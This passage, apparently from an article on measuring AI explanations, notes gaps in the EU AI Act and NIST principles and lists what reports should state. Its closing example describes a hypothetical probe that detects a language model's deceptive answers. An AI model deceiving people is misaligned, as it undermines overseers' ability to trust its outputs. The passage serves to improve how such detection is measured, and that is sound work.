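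Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will also give people a right to a clear explanation of such a system's role in certain important decisions. It requires these systems to perform consistently, but this covers accuracy and robustness, not explanations. None of these laws sets a minimum level of agreement between explanations. The US standards agency NIST lists accuracy but not repeatability among its four principles for explainable AI.

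### What to report

Until a rule sets such a minimum, readers can judge a measurement only if the report states:

- every setting, including the inputs, baseline, output measure and seeds
- the range tested for each setting, and any conclusion that changed within it
- an interval for each main number, and whether it covers new data, new seeds or both
- the result of the same procedure on a null model
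- for a detector, the catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate, and how a simpler method did on the same cases

For example, a report on a hypothetical deception probe might state that the probe caught 60 of 100 deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of 50% to 69% for new answers from the same model. The report might add that probes on neighbouring layers caught 52 to 63, a probe on a randomly initialised model caught 4, and asking the model directly caught 35. A reader could then see that the choice of layer matters much less than the choice between the probe and a direct question.
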